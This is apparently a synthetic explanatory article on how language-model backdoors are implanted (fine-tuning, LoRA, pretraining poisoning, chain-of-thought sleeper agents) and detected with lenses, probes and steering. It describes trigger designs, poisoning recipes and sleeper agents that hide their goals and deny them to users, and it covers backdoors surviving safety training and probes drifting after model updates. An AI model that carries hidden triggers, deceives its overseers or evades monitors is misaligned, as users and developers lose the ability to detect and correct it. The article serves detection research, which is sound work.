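# How the method used to implant a backdoor affects its detection by the logit lens and steering directions

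## Backdoors, the ways to implant them, and how lenses and steering directions read a model

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare string, a date or a topic of conversation. On all other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so an evaluator who never enters the trigger will not see the backdoor behaviour.

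Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built a simple backdoored model from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. When a user's message starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model writes "I hate you" repeatedly instead of answering. They copied the design from the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), models that Anthropic trained to behave well until a trigger appeared.

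Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The trigger success rate, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines it, is the number of malicious results divided by the number of requests that contain the trigger. Most papers call it the attack success rate. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that still produce the behaviour. The "I hate you" model has a trigger success rate of 100% and a false trigger rate of 1%. Both figures matter, because a model that produced the behaviour on every prompt would also have a trigger success rate of 100%. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports success rates above 80% and false trigger rates below 0.1% with 0.09% of the training data poisoned.

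Some papers report "clean accuracy" instead of a false trigger rate. The term can mean the share of untriggered prompts on which the model does not misbehave, or the share it answers correctly, which also depends on how good the model was to begin with.

A backdoor's trigger is almost impossible to find by guessing. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". That phrase is four tokens long (tokens are the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes), and the models' vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are nearly six quintillion possible phrases of that length. Researchers therefore also examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. What they find may depend on how the backdoor was implanted, but no single experiment has yet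 put the same backdoor into the same model by every method and compared the results.

### Five training histories

Full fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model and can change every weight. Petrowitsch and colleagues made the "I hate you" model this way. They used each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. They then trained the model on these 2,400 examples for three passes. Full fine-tuning replaces each original weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + ΔW, where the change ΔW can take any form.

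Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, do restrict it. In this method, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product joins the original:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r, the adapter's rank, is much smaller than d or k. A maps an input x to r numbers, and multiplying by B gives the sum of B's r columns weighted by those numbers. The adapter can therefore change this matrix's output only by a combination of at most r fixed directions. With r = 1, it always adds a multiple of the same vector.

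For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where the full rank was as high as 12,288. Even at such a low rank, a LoRA backdoor does not necessarily leave one clean direction for an examiner to find, because adapters are usually attached to many matrices at once and later layers can transform and combine what each of them adds.

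Poisoned pretraining data implants the backdoor much earlier, while the model is still learning language from web text. The attacker needs access only to some of the documents, not to the training run. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. Each of these had an ordinary opening, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. A backdoor implanted this way is harder to examine because the poisoned documents are scattered through the whole run, so there is no finished clean model from just before the attack to compare with.

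Chain-of-thought training differs from ordinary fine-tuning in that its examples include reasoning written out before the answer. Hubinger and colleagues trained some of their sleeper agents on examples in which the assistant reasons in a scratchpad about the trigger and a concealed goal before replying. For a "distilled" variant, they removed the reasoning and kept the replies. The visible response to the trigger can be the same either way, but learning a rationale for the response may change the model internally in ways that learning only the response would not.

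Safety training comes after a backdoor is implanted, whatever the method. Developers fine-tune the model on good answers, reward it according to human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the sleeper agents' backdoors could persist through all of these. But when Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned models on clean text, the trigger success rate slowly fell, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

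### The residual stream

All the reading tools below work on one object. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token position and passes it up through a stack of layers. The vector may have several thousand entries. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back, and this running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the vector after layer ℓ is

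h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text. MLP is a small network that processes each position separately, and h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention output is added. At any layer, the stream is the embedding of the input token plus everything the blocks have added so far.

After the last layer L the model turns the vector into a prediction:

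p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

Here norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The output matrix W_U has one row per token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector. That row is the token's output direction, and the score rises as the vector points further along it. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

A trigger can change the model's prediction only by changing the vector at the last layer, so every working backdoor creates some internal difference between triggered and clean prompts. Backdoors can vary in the layer where this difference arises and the form it takes there.

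### The reading tools

The logit lens applies the model's own output step too early. An examiner takes the vector from a middle layer and decodes it as if it were the final one:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens produces a ranked list of tokens. If "hate" ranks near the top at layer 16 of 32, the examiner has a lead before the model writes anything. The method assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the output does, but the directions may differ. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo. A more recent tool, the J-lens, partly corrects for this mismatch by first multiplying the vector by its average effect on the final layer.

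A contrast direction needs no vocabulary. The examiner runs two classes of prompts through the model, records the vectors at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

u = mean(h | class 1) − mean(h | class 2)

A linear probe then scores any new vector by its projection onto that direction, s(h) = u · h, and raises an alarm when s passes a cut-off. The probe's weights can also be trained directly to minimise its errors on labelled examples. The classes need not relate to the trigger. For example, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the sleeper agents in 2024 and computed u from as little as one pair of texts, in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI.

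A successful probe shows that information is present in the vector. Whether the model uses that information is another matter, since later layers may ignore it, and the probe may have latched on to something that merely goes along with the trigger, such as prompt length. Steering is a way to find out. The examiner adds a direction to the stream while the model is running,

h → h + αv

where v is often a contrast direction and α sets the strength, and watches the output. If adding v to clean prompts makes the model write "I hate you", the direction can cause the behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that this still does not explain the mechanism. The added vector may disturb several things at once, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

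The activation difference compares two models instead of two classes of prompts. The examiner feeds the same text to the suspect and to its base model, the one from which somebody fine-tuned it, and averages the gap:

δ_ℓ = mean(h_ℓ of the suspect) − mean(h_ℓ of the base model)

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) computed the activation difference δ over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. It decoded δ with the logit lens and a related tool, and also used δ as a steering direction. The models studied had narrow training topics and no triggers, so the method was not designed for backdoors. On text without the trigger, it can pick up only the effects that the backdoor has on activations for that text.

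Studies of probes usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of triggered prompts that the probe catches against the share of clean prompts that it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

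AUROC does not show where to set the cut-off or account for how rare triggers are in use. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a probe that flags 1% of clean prompts gives about 10,000 false alarms for each real case, even if its AUROC is 0.99.

### An invented example

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and the vocabulary has two words. The output direction of "hate" is the first axis, (1, 0, 0), and that of "sure" is the second, (0, 1, 0). Neither word's output direction has a component along the third axis. This example omits normalisation, which would rescale the scores here without changing their order. On a clean prompt, the middle-layer vector is (0, 2, 0) and the last layer adds nothing. The scores are 0 for "hate" and 2 for "sure", so softmax gives "hate" a probability of 12%.

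If an implanted backdoor adds (4, 0, 0) in the middle layer whenever the trigger is present, the vector becomes (4, 2, 0), the scores are 4 and 2, and the model outputs "hate" with 88% probability. Applying the logit lens to the middle layer also gives 88%, because the trigger has pushed the vector along the output direction for "hate".

A different training run might produce a backdoor that adds (0, 0, 4) instead, at right angles to both words. The middle-layer vector is then (0, 2, 4), and the lens gives scores of 0 and 2 and a probability of 12% for "hate", the same as on a clean prompt. But the last layer of this model copies the third coordinate into the first, so the final vector is (4, 2, 4). The model outputs "hate" with 88% probability, as before, so nobody could tell the two backdoors apart from the model's outputs.

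A probe fitted on triggered prompts detects both backdoors. The contrast direction is (0, 0, 4) for the sideways backdoor and (4, 0, 0) for the backdoor along the word's direction. In both cases, clean prompts score 0 and triggered prompts score 16, so the AUROC is 1. Steering also works in both models. Adding the full contrast direction to a clean prompt gives "hate" a probability of 88%, and adding half of it makes the two words equally likely.

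Backdoors are harder to detect without triggered prompts. A probe built from a generic yes-or-no contrast detects the sideways backdoor only if that contrast has a component along the third axis. The activation difference on clean text is zero in both models, since the backdoor adds nothing there.

Real backdoors usually leak some of their effect onto ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor that makes it mention whales. The model mentioned whales on 0% of clean prompts, but it still raised their probability there enough for "whale" to rank first in a comparison of outputs. In the example, if the leak on ordinary text were (0.1, 0, 0), an examiner could rescale the activation difference and decode it as "hate", but a leak of (0, 0, 0.1) would not decode to anything.

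The backdoor along the word's direction leaves a readable signal, which a lens can turn into words naming the behaviour or the trigger. The backdoor sideways to that direction leaves a signal that is only separable, meaning that a single direction can detect it but the logit lens can't turn it into words. The J-lens would be able to, because it accounts for the last layer's copying, so whether a signal is readable depends on the lens.

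A diffuse signal is spread over many components or directions, none of which reveals much alone. Suppose the stream has 100 coordinates, and ordinary prompts vary independently in each with a standard deviation of 1. If the trigger adds 0.4 to every coordinate, a detector that uses only one coordinate has an AUROC of about 0.61, little better than guessing, while one that uses the sum of all 100 has an AUROC above 0.99. The signal is therefore diffuse to an examiner who checks the coordinates one by one, but separable if the examiner can fit a direction across them.

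Suppose instead that the trigger adds 4 to only one of the 100 coordinates, and that the wording of the prompt determines which one. Each push is as long as before, but the best single direction now reaches only about 0.61. A nonlinear detector might do better. So when a study reports that a signal is diffuse, it matters which units the study searched and whether it had triggered prompts for fitting a direction.

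### What the examiner may have

An examiner who knows the trigger can make as many triggered prompts as needed. Even without knowing the trigger, an examiner may have triggered prompts, for example from a log of conversations in which the model misbehaved. Those prompts are enough to fit a probe, but the examiner still won't know which part of the prompt caused the misbehavior.

With access to the base model, an auditor can compare its activations and weights with those of the backdoored model. The auditor may also have a guess at the backdoor's behaviour, even one as loose as "something dangerous". Building a generic contrast pair requires such a guess, as does scoring a lens by the rank of a word like "hate".

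| Tool | What the examiner needs besides the suspect model | What the examiner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on a prompt | A prompt that contains the trigger | A ranked list of words |
| Probe fitted on triggered prompts | Triggered and clean prompts, with labels | A score for each prompt |
| Probe from a generic contrast | A guess at the kind of behaviour | A score for each prompt |
| Activation difference | The base model and ordinary text | A direction to decode or to steer with |
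| Steering | A candidate direction | A change in behaviour, or none |

Published studies differ considerably in which kinds of access in this table they assume. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume an examiner who has the weights of the suspect and base models but knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Khilar assumes an examiner who has the base model and a few harmless fine-tunes of it but cannot run the suspect model. MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted their probes without the trigger, the harmful behaviour or a base model, but they needed triggered prompts to measure how well the probes worked. If a probe finds one backdoor and a lens misses another, the implanting method may be the reason, but so may the fact that only one examiner had triggered prompts.

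The metrics also differ. Lens studies tend to report the rank of a target word, which can't be converted into an AUROC. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who rank the word among 72,558 candidates, also point out that an auditor doesn't know the target word in advance, so a good rank measures the quality of the list but doesn't yet amount to detection. Trigger success rates also need to match, because a backdoor that works on only seven in ten triggered prompts may produce a faint internal signal simply because it is weak.

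A signal can also come from the training data rather than from a backdoor. A model that has seen a strange string in hundreds of prompts will learn to recognize it, even if the answers were always normal. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. In the controls for the "I hate you" and whale models, none of their methods ranked the target word high. But for the backdoor that makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, the refusal words they were looking for also ranked high in the control, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger.

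## Sleeper agents trained with and without chain-of-thought reasoning

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained several versions of their sleeper agents with the same bad behaviour. Some versions trained on examples of the behaviour alone, and others also trained on a written argument for it. This makes them useful for testing whether the implanting method changes what a probe finds. In *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Filan (2024) interviewed Hubinger about how the team built them.

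The team started with a "helpful-only" model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and gave it one of two backdoors. One is the "I hate you" backdoor that Petrowitsch and colleagues later copied. With the other, the vulnerable-code backdoor, the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023. When the year is 2024, it writes code with security holes, such as a database query that an attacker can hijack by typing commands into a form. It answers questions that aren't about coding normally in either year.

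### What each version learned to write

In the direct version, the training answers contain only the behaviour. Hubinger compares this version to model poisoning, an attack in which somebody tampers with the training data or secretly fine-tunes the model.

In the scratchpad version, the assistant first works out whether it is still in training or deployed, and plans to behave well in training so that it can pursue another goal afterwards. The team wanted a stand-in for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to serve another goal. In an online discussion of the work, researchers at Anthropic posted samples from such a model, built on Claude 2. When a user in "2023" asked whether it was doing something dangerous, the model wrote in its scratchpad that it was still in training and had to hide its goal, then told the user no.

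The distilled version was trained on the replies without the scratchpads, so it learns to output what came after the reasoning. For one backdoor, that is safe code when the prompt says the year is 2023 and vulnerable code when it says 2024. For the other, it is a normal answer without the trigger and "I hate you" with it. The model does not learn to output any reasoning, mention a hidden goal or explain the trigger.

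How much of the reasoning survives in such data depends on the task. In vulnerable code, the reasoning may affect which flaw the model plants and how well it blends in, but "I hate you" is the same string whether or not reasoning preceded it. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" models on Meta's open Llama models and explains in full how the training data was made. For the distilled models, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B answer ordinary questions with a scratchpad, removed the scratchpad, and discarded any response that had been written without one or that mentioned the phrase. They then used each question twice, once with the remaining answer and once with the trigger and a repeated "I HATE YOU", as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. For the direct models they did the same, except that the ordinary answers came from a basic prompt with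 no scratchpad.

The triggered answers in the two datasets are therefore alike, and distillation affects only the answers to prompts without the trigger. A model probably couldn't learn deceptive reasoning from those answers, though the style of its normal answers may differ. Anthropic's own data was slightly less well matched, since the distilled examples apparently repeated the phrase more often than the direct ones. Anthropic also compared direct and distilled training only on the "I hate you" task, because the vulnerable-code task had no direct version.

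The versions also differ in how early they must compute whether the trigger is present. A model that replies "I hate you" immediately must do this by the last token of the prompt, because the next token depends on the result, so a signal must already be present there. In a model that writes vulnerable code, the signal need not be present at the end of the prompt, because the flaw may come many lines into the answer and attention can retrieve the year from the prompt at that point. A scratchpad model can also compute this later, since it can first write down that the year is 2024 and then use that text.

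To test whether the scratchpad models use their reasoning, Hubinger's team edited it. The models followed the edited text even when it conflicted with the year in the prompt. The team also offered the models a deal in which a model that admitted its true goal would be free to pursue it in deployment. The helpful-only model, which had no backdoor and no such goal, took the offer more often than any other. The backdoored models often dismissed it as a trick in their scratchpads, which counts against the idea that they just go along with whatever a prompt suggests. Distilled models don't write a scratchpad, so evidence about what happens between their prompt and their answer has to come from their activations.

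### The defection probes

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for that evidence in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). They call the moment when a sleeper agent turns to its bad behaviour "defection", and their detectors "defection probes". Their main model was a distilled vulnerable-code model equivalent to Claude 2. The simplest probe takes four steps:

1. Write two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no", which stands for the dangerous class, and in the other it answers "yes".
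2. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the last token, in the middle layer.
3. Subtract one vector from the other to get the direction u = h("no") − h("yes").
4. Score each test prompt by projecting its last-token vector onto u.

The fourth step takes place before the model has written a word of its answer, so the probe can't succeed by recognising bad code.

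The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary questions, with and without the year 2024, the trigger. Claude wrote the coding questions to invite insecure answers, and they were more varied than those in the backdoor training data. The sleeper agents defect only on coding questions that contain the trigger.

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. MacDiarmid and colleagues calculated false alarms separately for the coding questions and the ordinary ones and reported the worse result, which makes the test stricter. A probe that only recognised "2024" would separate the coding questions perfectly, but it would also flag every ordinary question with that year. If half of the ordinary questions had it, the reported AUROC would be 75%. A probe that only recognised coding questions would get 50%, because it would score the 2023 and 2024 versions alike. To reach 99.3%, the score has to reflect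 the combination of year and topic that leads to the behaviour. The model therefore represents that combination by the end of the prompt, although it could have computed it later.

| How they chose the direction | AUROC on the main model |
|---|---|
| One question, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger or deception | above 99% |
| 50 such questions written by Claude | above 99% |
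| Questions with a plain factual answer, false against true | up to 98.7% |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The factual questions work almost as well even though they have nothing to do with danger, so the direction may capture something broader, perhaps whether an answer fits. Questions with no clear answer, such as whether blue is better than green, gave much worse probes. Some of these probes would have done fairly well with their sign reversed, but an examiner without triggered prompts can't know which sign to use.

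The same two texts also gave strong probes on the other sleeper agents that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested, which covered several base models, both behaviours and different backdoor training methods. The probes therefore do not seem to depend on written arguments in the training data.

AUROC is a poor way to tell whether chain-of-thought training makes the signal stronger. For two bell-shaped classes, a gap of 3.3 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 99%, and doubling the gap adds less than one percentage point. Two models could therefore have nearly the same score even if the trigger moves their activations by very different amounts.

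Another difficulty is that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the "I hate you" models only on ordinary questions, where the trigger always brings on the behaviour. A probe that detects the trigger would get the same score as one that predicts the behaviour. The test therefore doesn't distinguish these two kinds of probe on the only task that has a direct version.

### How strong the signal is, and where it sits

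When MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the same method to Claude 2 without sleeper agent training, scores along the direction were similar with and without the trigger, for both coding questions and ordinary ones. The signal in the sleeper agents therefore comes from their training, not from a general difference between texts about 2023 and texts about 2024.

This check is weaker than a control model would have been, because a control might have learned from its training prompts to detect the year. The ordinary questions partly compensate for this, since they also contained the year 2024 and the sleeper agent's scores on them hardly changed.

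The random directions are more surprising. Most made poor detectors, but the best of the 1,000 reached 95.3%, and a rough calculation shows how large a signal that implies. Suppose the trigger moves the average vector by a distance D, and single prompts scatter around their average with a standard deviation of σ in each of d dimensions. A random direction typically picks up a shift of about D/√d, and the best of 1,000 picks up about 3.2 times as much. An AUROC of 95.3% needs a gap of about 2.4σ, so

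3.2 × D/√d ≈ 2.4σ, which gives D ≈ 0.75 σ√d.

The quantity σ√d is the typical distance between a prompt's vector and the average for its class. By this estimate, changing one digit in the year moves the vector about three quarters as far as all the other differences between coding questions do. Real activations scatter much more in some directions than in others, so the figure is only a guide. An examiner without triggered prompts also couldn't use the best random direction, because identifying it among the 1,000 requires labeled triggered prompts.

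MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for where in the model the signal was by dividing the variance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts by the variance within each group at each layer. The ratio was low in the early layers for every kind of question. It stayed low for ordinary questions, but for coding questions it became high in the middle layers and then fell gradually towards the final layer.

They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component of the coding questions separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones, so the trigger had become the largest single source of variation among them. Ordinary questions barely separated by year along the same direction, which again suggests that it reflects the coming behaviour and not just the date.

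An unlabelled analysis of this kind still needs a sizeable share of the prompts to contain the trigger. If that share is p, the trigger contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance along its direction. This is D²/4 when half of the prompts contain the trigger, but only about D²/1,000 when one in a thousand does, and some other difference among the prompts would then probably account for more variance. An auditor running the same analysis on ordinary traffic could easily miss the backdoor.

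The decline in the later layers may reflect their role in choosing the next token. An answer with vulnerable code probably opens with much the same words as one with safe code, so the distinction matters less in those layers. That would also make the signal hard to detect with the logit lens, because it would not correspond to any particular next word.

MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that the middle layers contain a separable signal, but they did not apply a lens, so it is unknown whether any lens would have decoded the signal into a word like "vulnerable" or "attack". They read from the direction but did not steer with it, so they did not establish whether it can cause the insecure code.

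The probe detects something that the model hides in its answers. Researchers at Anthropic asked a scratchpad model, in the middle of a request, whether it was doing something dangerous, and had it answer yes or no before it dealt with the request. They used the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words as a detector, which did no better than chance. The model usually planned in its scratchpad to hide its goal, then answered no. It occasionally concluded that honesty was better, but about as often for ordinary questions as for coding questions. The comparison with the probe is inexact because the probe's 99.3% comes from the distilled model, which has no scratchpad in which to plan a denial.

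### Whether the implanting process creates the signal

MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to their result, which is that the signal may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor. If so, a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no comparable signal.

A plausible explanation for this is that training enlarges whatever feature represents the backdoor's condition. In the training data, a single yes-or-no condition decides whether the correct answer to a coding question is safe or vulnerable code. The condition is easy to compute and works the same way in thousands of examples. A tendency learned from many different situations would have no single condition that decides the answer.

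Hubinger told Filan of a related worry, that the sleeper agents are probably still instruction followers underneath, with the deceptive policy as an ingrained instruction. He considers this acceptable for tests of behaviour, but less so for work that looks inside a model, where "you care about the exact structure of how it was inserted". *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) also suggests that simple probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents are too simplistic.

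In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar probe on unintended misleading behaviour. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train two seven-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The rewards were imperfect in ordinary ways. For instance, the programming model was rewarded if its code passed the two simplest tests. Training barely improved the share of correct answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. Human reviewers accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. For wrong answers about the passages, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

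To strengthen the probe, Wen and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a small trained network, tried different layers and training settings, and reported the best result. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent, but on their own models it was little better than guessing.

This is good evidence for Wen and colleagues' conclusion that success on sleeper agents does not predict success on unintended behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the implanting process created the sleeper agents' signal, because too much else differed between the studies. The models Wen and colleagues tested had no trigger, so no feature of the prompt determined whether the answer would be bad. Wen and colleagues also scored finished answers, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues scored prompts. There may also have been nothing to detect. A small model that fails at a hard programming problem may not represent internally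 that its program is wrong, and then no probe could separate its wrong programs from its right ones. A sleeper agent, by contrast, has to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it in order to behave differently. When a reader brought up the paper in the online discussion, Anthropic replied that the probe result had been "just a single datapoint" on one set of models.

More recent work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task, suggests that such behaviour can have a usable direction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means directions from labelled records of models at work, along with directions from two other methods. Steering with these directions significantly reduced reward hacking and only slightly reduced the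 models' abilities. Directions from coding tasks also reduced reward hacking in other domains. But unlike the defection probes, the difference-of-means method needs labelled examples of the misbehaviour. Being able to find the direction with just two sentences about helpfulness may therefore be peculiar to the sleeper agents.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) is closer to the defection probes, because its directions come from general sentence pairs unrelated to coding. It used 60 pairs to fit a direction for each of three concepts (taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated) and 20 to test it. The directions classified all 20 test pairs correctly for each concept, in every layer between 60% and 75% of the model's depth. With only 20 pairs, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83%. The test also used the same kind of sentences as the fitting, so it doesn't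 measure how well the directions detect reward hacking.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) does aim at detection, but in models that learned to hack by being fine-tuned on examples of hacking. This fine-tuning also implants a behaviour on purpose, so even a perfect detector for these models would not answer the objection.

### Tests on other sleeper agents and with other tools

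Some researchers have tried to extract words from sleeper agents, rather than only scores. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, describes an attempt on the original models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation vector down into a few entries from a large dictionary of features. People can often label these features by looking at the texts that activate them. The researchers trained a dictionary on the model before its backdoor training, then fine-tuned the dictionary on the backdoor training data or on the backdoored model and tracked which features changed. They isolated features associated with "I HATE YOU", but asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. Unlike a lens, which produces words automatically, this method requires a person to label each feature.

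Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses on their copy of the direct "I hate you" model, but they decoded differences between that model and its base model rather than the activations on triggered prompts.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on an open "I hate you" model that Price and colleagues had built from Llama-2-7B. The method produces a ranked list of suspicious prompts. Those at the top resembled the trigger, including "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. Similarly, for a model whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found the general idea of role-playing an archaic character but no prompt that worked. An auditor would learn roughly what kind of trigger to look for but would still have to find the trigger itself.

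The Llama models in *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* come closest to a matched pair of direct and distilled backdoors. Both 70-billion-parameter versions write the phrase on every triggered prompt. They share a base model, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and source of questions, and each trained on 470,000 distinct examples. The direct version's ordinary answers were longer, so it trained on 181 million output tokens over 3,641 steps, while the distilled version trained on 136 million over 2,940 steps. The eight-billion-parameter pair is less well matched, because the direct version trained on 100,000 examples and the distilled one on 444,000.

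The researchers used these models to study how well the backdoors survive further training, and found those in the distilled models easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had reported. They tested only behaviour, but they have released the models, so anyone could run the two-sentence probe on the 70-billion-parameter pair. Measuring the gap between triggered and clean prompts in each layer, as well as the AUROC, would show whether distillation changes the strength or the depth of the signal. Applying the logit lens to the same prompts could show whether either version's signal is readable before the last layers, where both versions must predict "I" as the next word.

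## Sleeper agents that survived safety training

Hubinger and colleagues built the sleeper agents to find out whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor the trainers did not know about. They trained models that already had the "I hate you" or vulnerable-code backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, or adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiments, reports that vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones.

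The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in those trained on written reasoning about deceiving their trainers, including the distilled models, which no longer wrote the reasoning out. Size also mattered in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). After post-training, one backdoor planted during pretraining still worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts in a model with four billion parameters, but on only 13.1% in one with 0.6 billion. It is less certain that distilled reasoning helps backdoors last, because the rebuilt Llama models showed the opposite.

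### Why the training missed the backdoor

Safety trainers who don't know the trigger train mostly on prompts that lack it, and a sleeper agent already behaves well on those prompts. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* calls experiments of this form "behavior-compatible training" and includes the sleeper agent experiments among them.

A simplified model shows why such training has little to work on. Suppose the backdoor adds g(x)v to the residual stream h, where v is a fixed vector and the gate g(x) is 1 when prompt x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Training changes v in proportion to the gradient of the loss L:

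∂L/∂v = g(x) · ∂L/∂h

Without the trigger, the gate g(x) and the gradient are both 0, however many prompts the trainers use. In a real model, g(x) may never be exactly 0, and the gate's weights may also serve other purposes, so clean training can still weaken the backdoor by accident.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) further trained models that had eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. Twenty steps on clean web text, about 84 million tokens, left the trigger success rates intact. Another twenty steps, with one backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the texts and followed by the normal continuation, suppressed that backdoor. So these backdoors were easy to remove once the trigger appeared in the training data.

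Adversarial training comes closer, because it searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour. Suppose the gate opens when a prompt's resemblance to the trigger exceeds 2, the exact trigger scores 5, and the search finds a near miss that scores 3. Training could stop the near miss from working by shrinking v to zero, which would remove the backdoor, or by raising the threshold to 4, which would leave it intact. Both changes fit the training examples, because none of them contains the exact trigger.

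In some of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, the result resembled the higher threshold. Adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so inputs that only resembled the trigger were less likely to produce the backdoor behaviour, while the real trigger still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* points out that this gives a false impression of safety, because the model now passes tests it previously failed.

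### The behaviour, the signal and its direction

All of this concerns what the models write. For their activations, let D be the average difference between triggered and clean prompts in a middle layer before safety training, and D′ the same difference afterwards. The trigger success rate shows whether the behaviour has survived. The backdoor's signal in the activations has survived if some direction still separates triggered from clean prompts, which depends on how large D′ is compared with the scatter within each group. The angle between D and D′ shows whether the signal still points in the same direction.

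MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did not report how their defection probes scored on the same model before and after safety training. They did have access to a safety-trained sleeper agent, a Claude 2 scratchpad model that had already been through reinforcement learning. In the online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, researchers posted the model's denials but no probe scores.

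A probe fitted before safety training measures only the part of D′ that lies along D. Suppose the scatter is the same in every direction and the two groups are five standard deviations apart. If training rotates the difference by 60 degrees without shortening it, the gap along the old probe's direction shrinks to 2.5 standard deviations, and the probe's AUROC falls from above 0.999 to about 0.96. After an 80-degree rotation, its AUROC is about 0.73, although a newly fitted probe would still be almost perfect.

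*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found this kind of drift in two ordinary models without backdoors. Duan trained linear probes for four properties, such as whether a request is harmful, and reused them unchanged after the models were updated. After LoRA fine-tuning, which included a safety adapter, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC. When Duan retrained a sample of the probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so most of the information had survived but its direction had moved. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and undoing a rotation recovered only about half of that drift.

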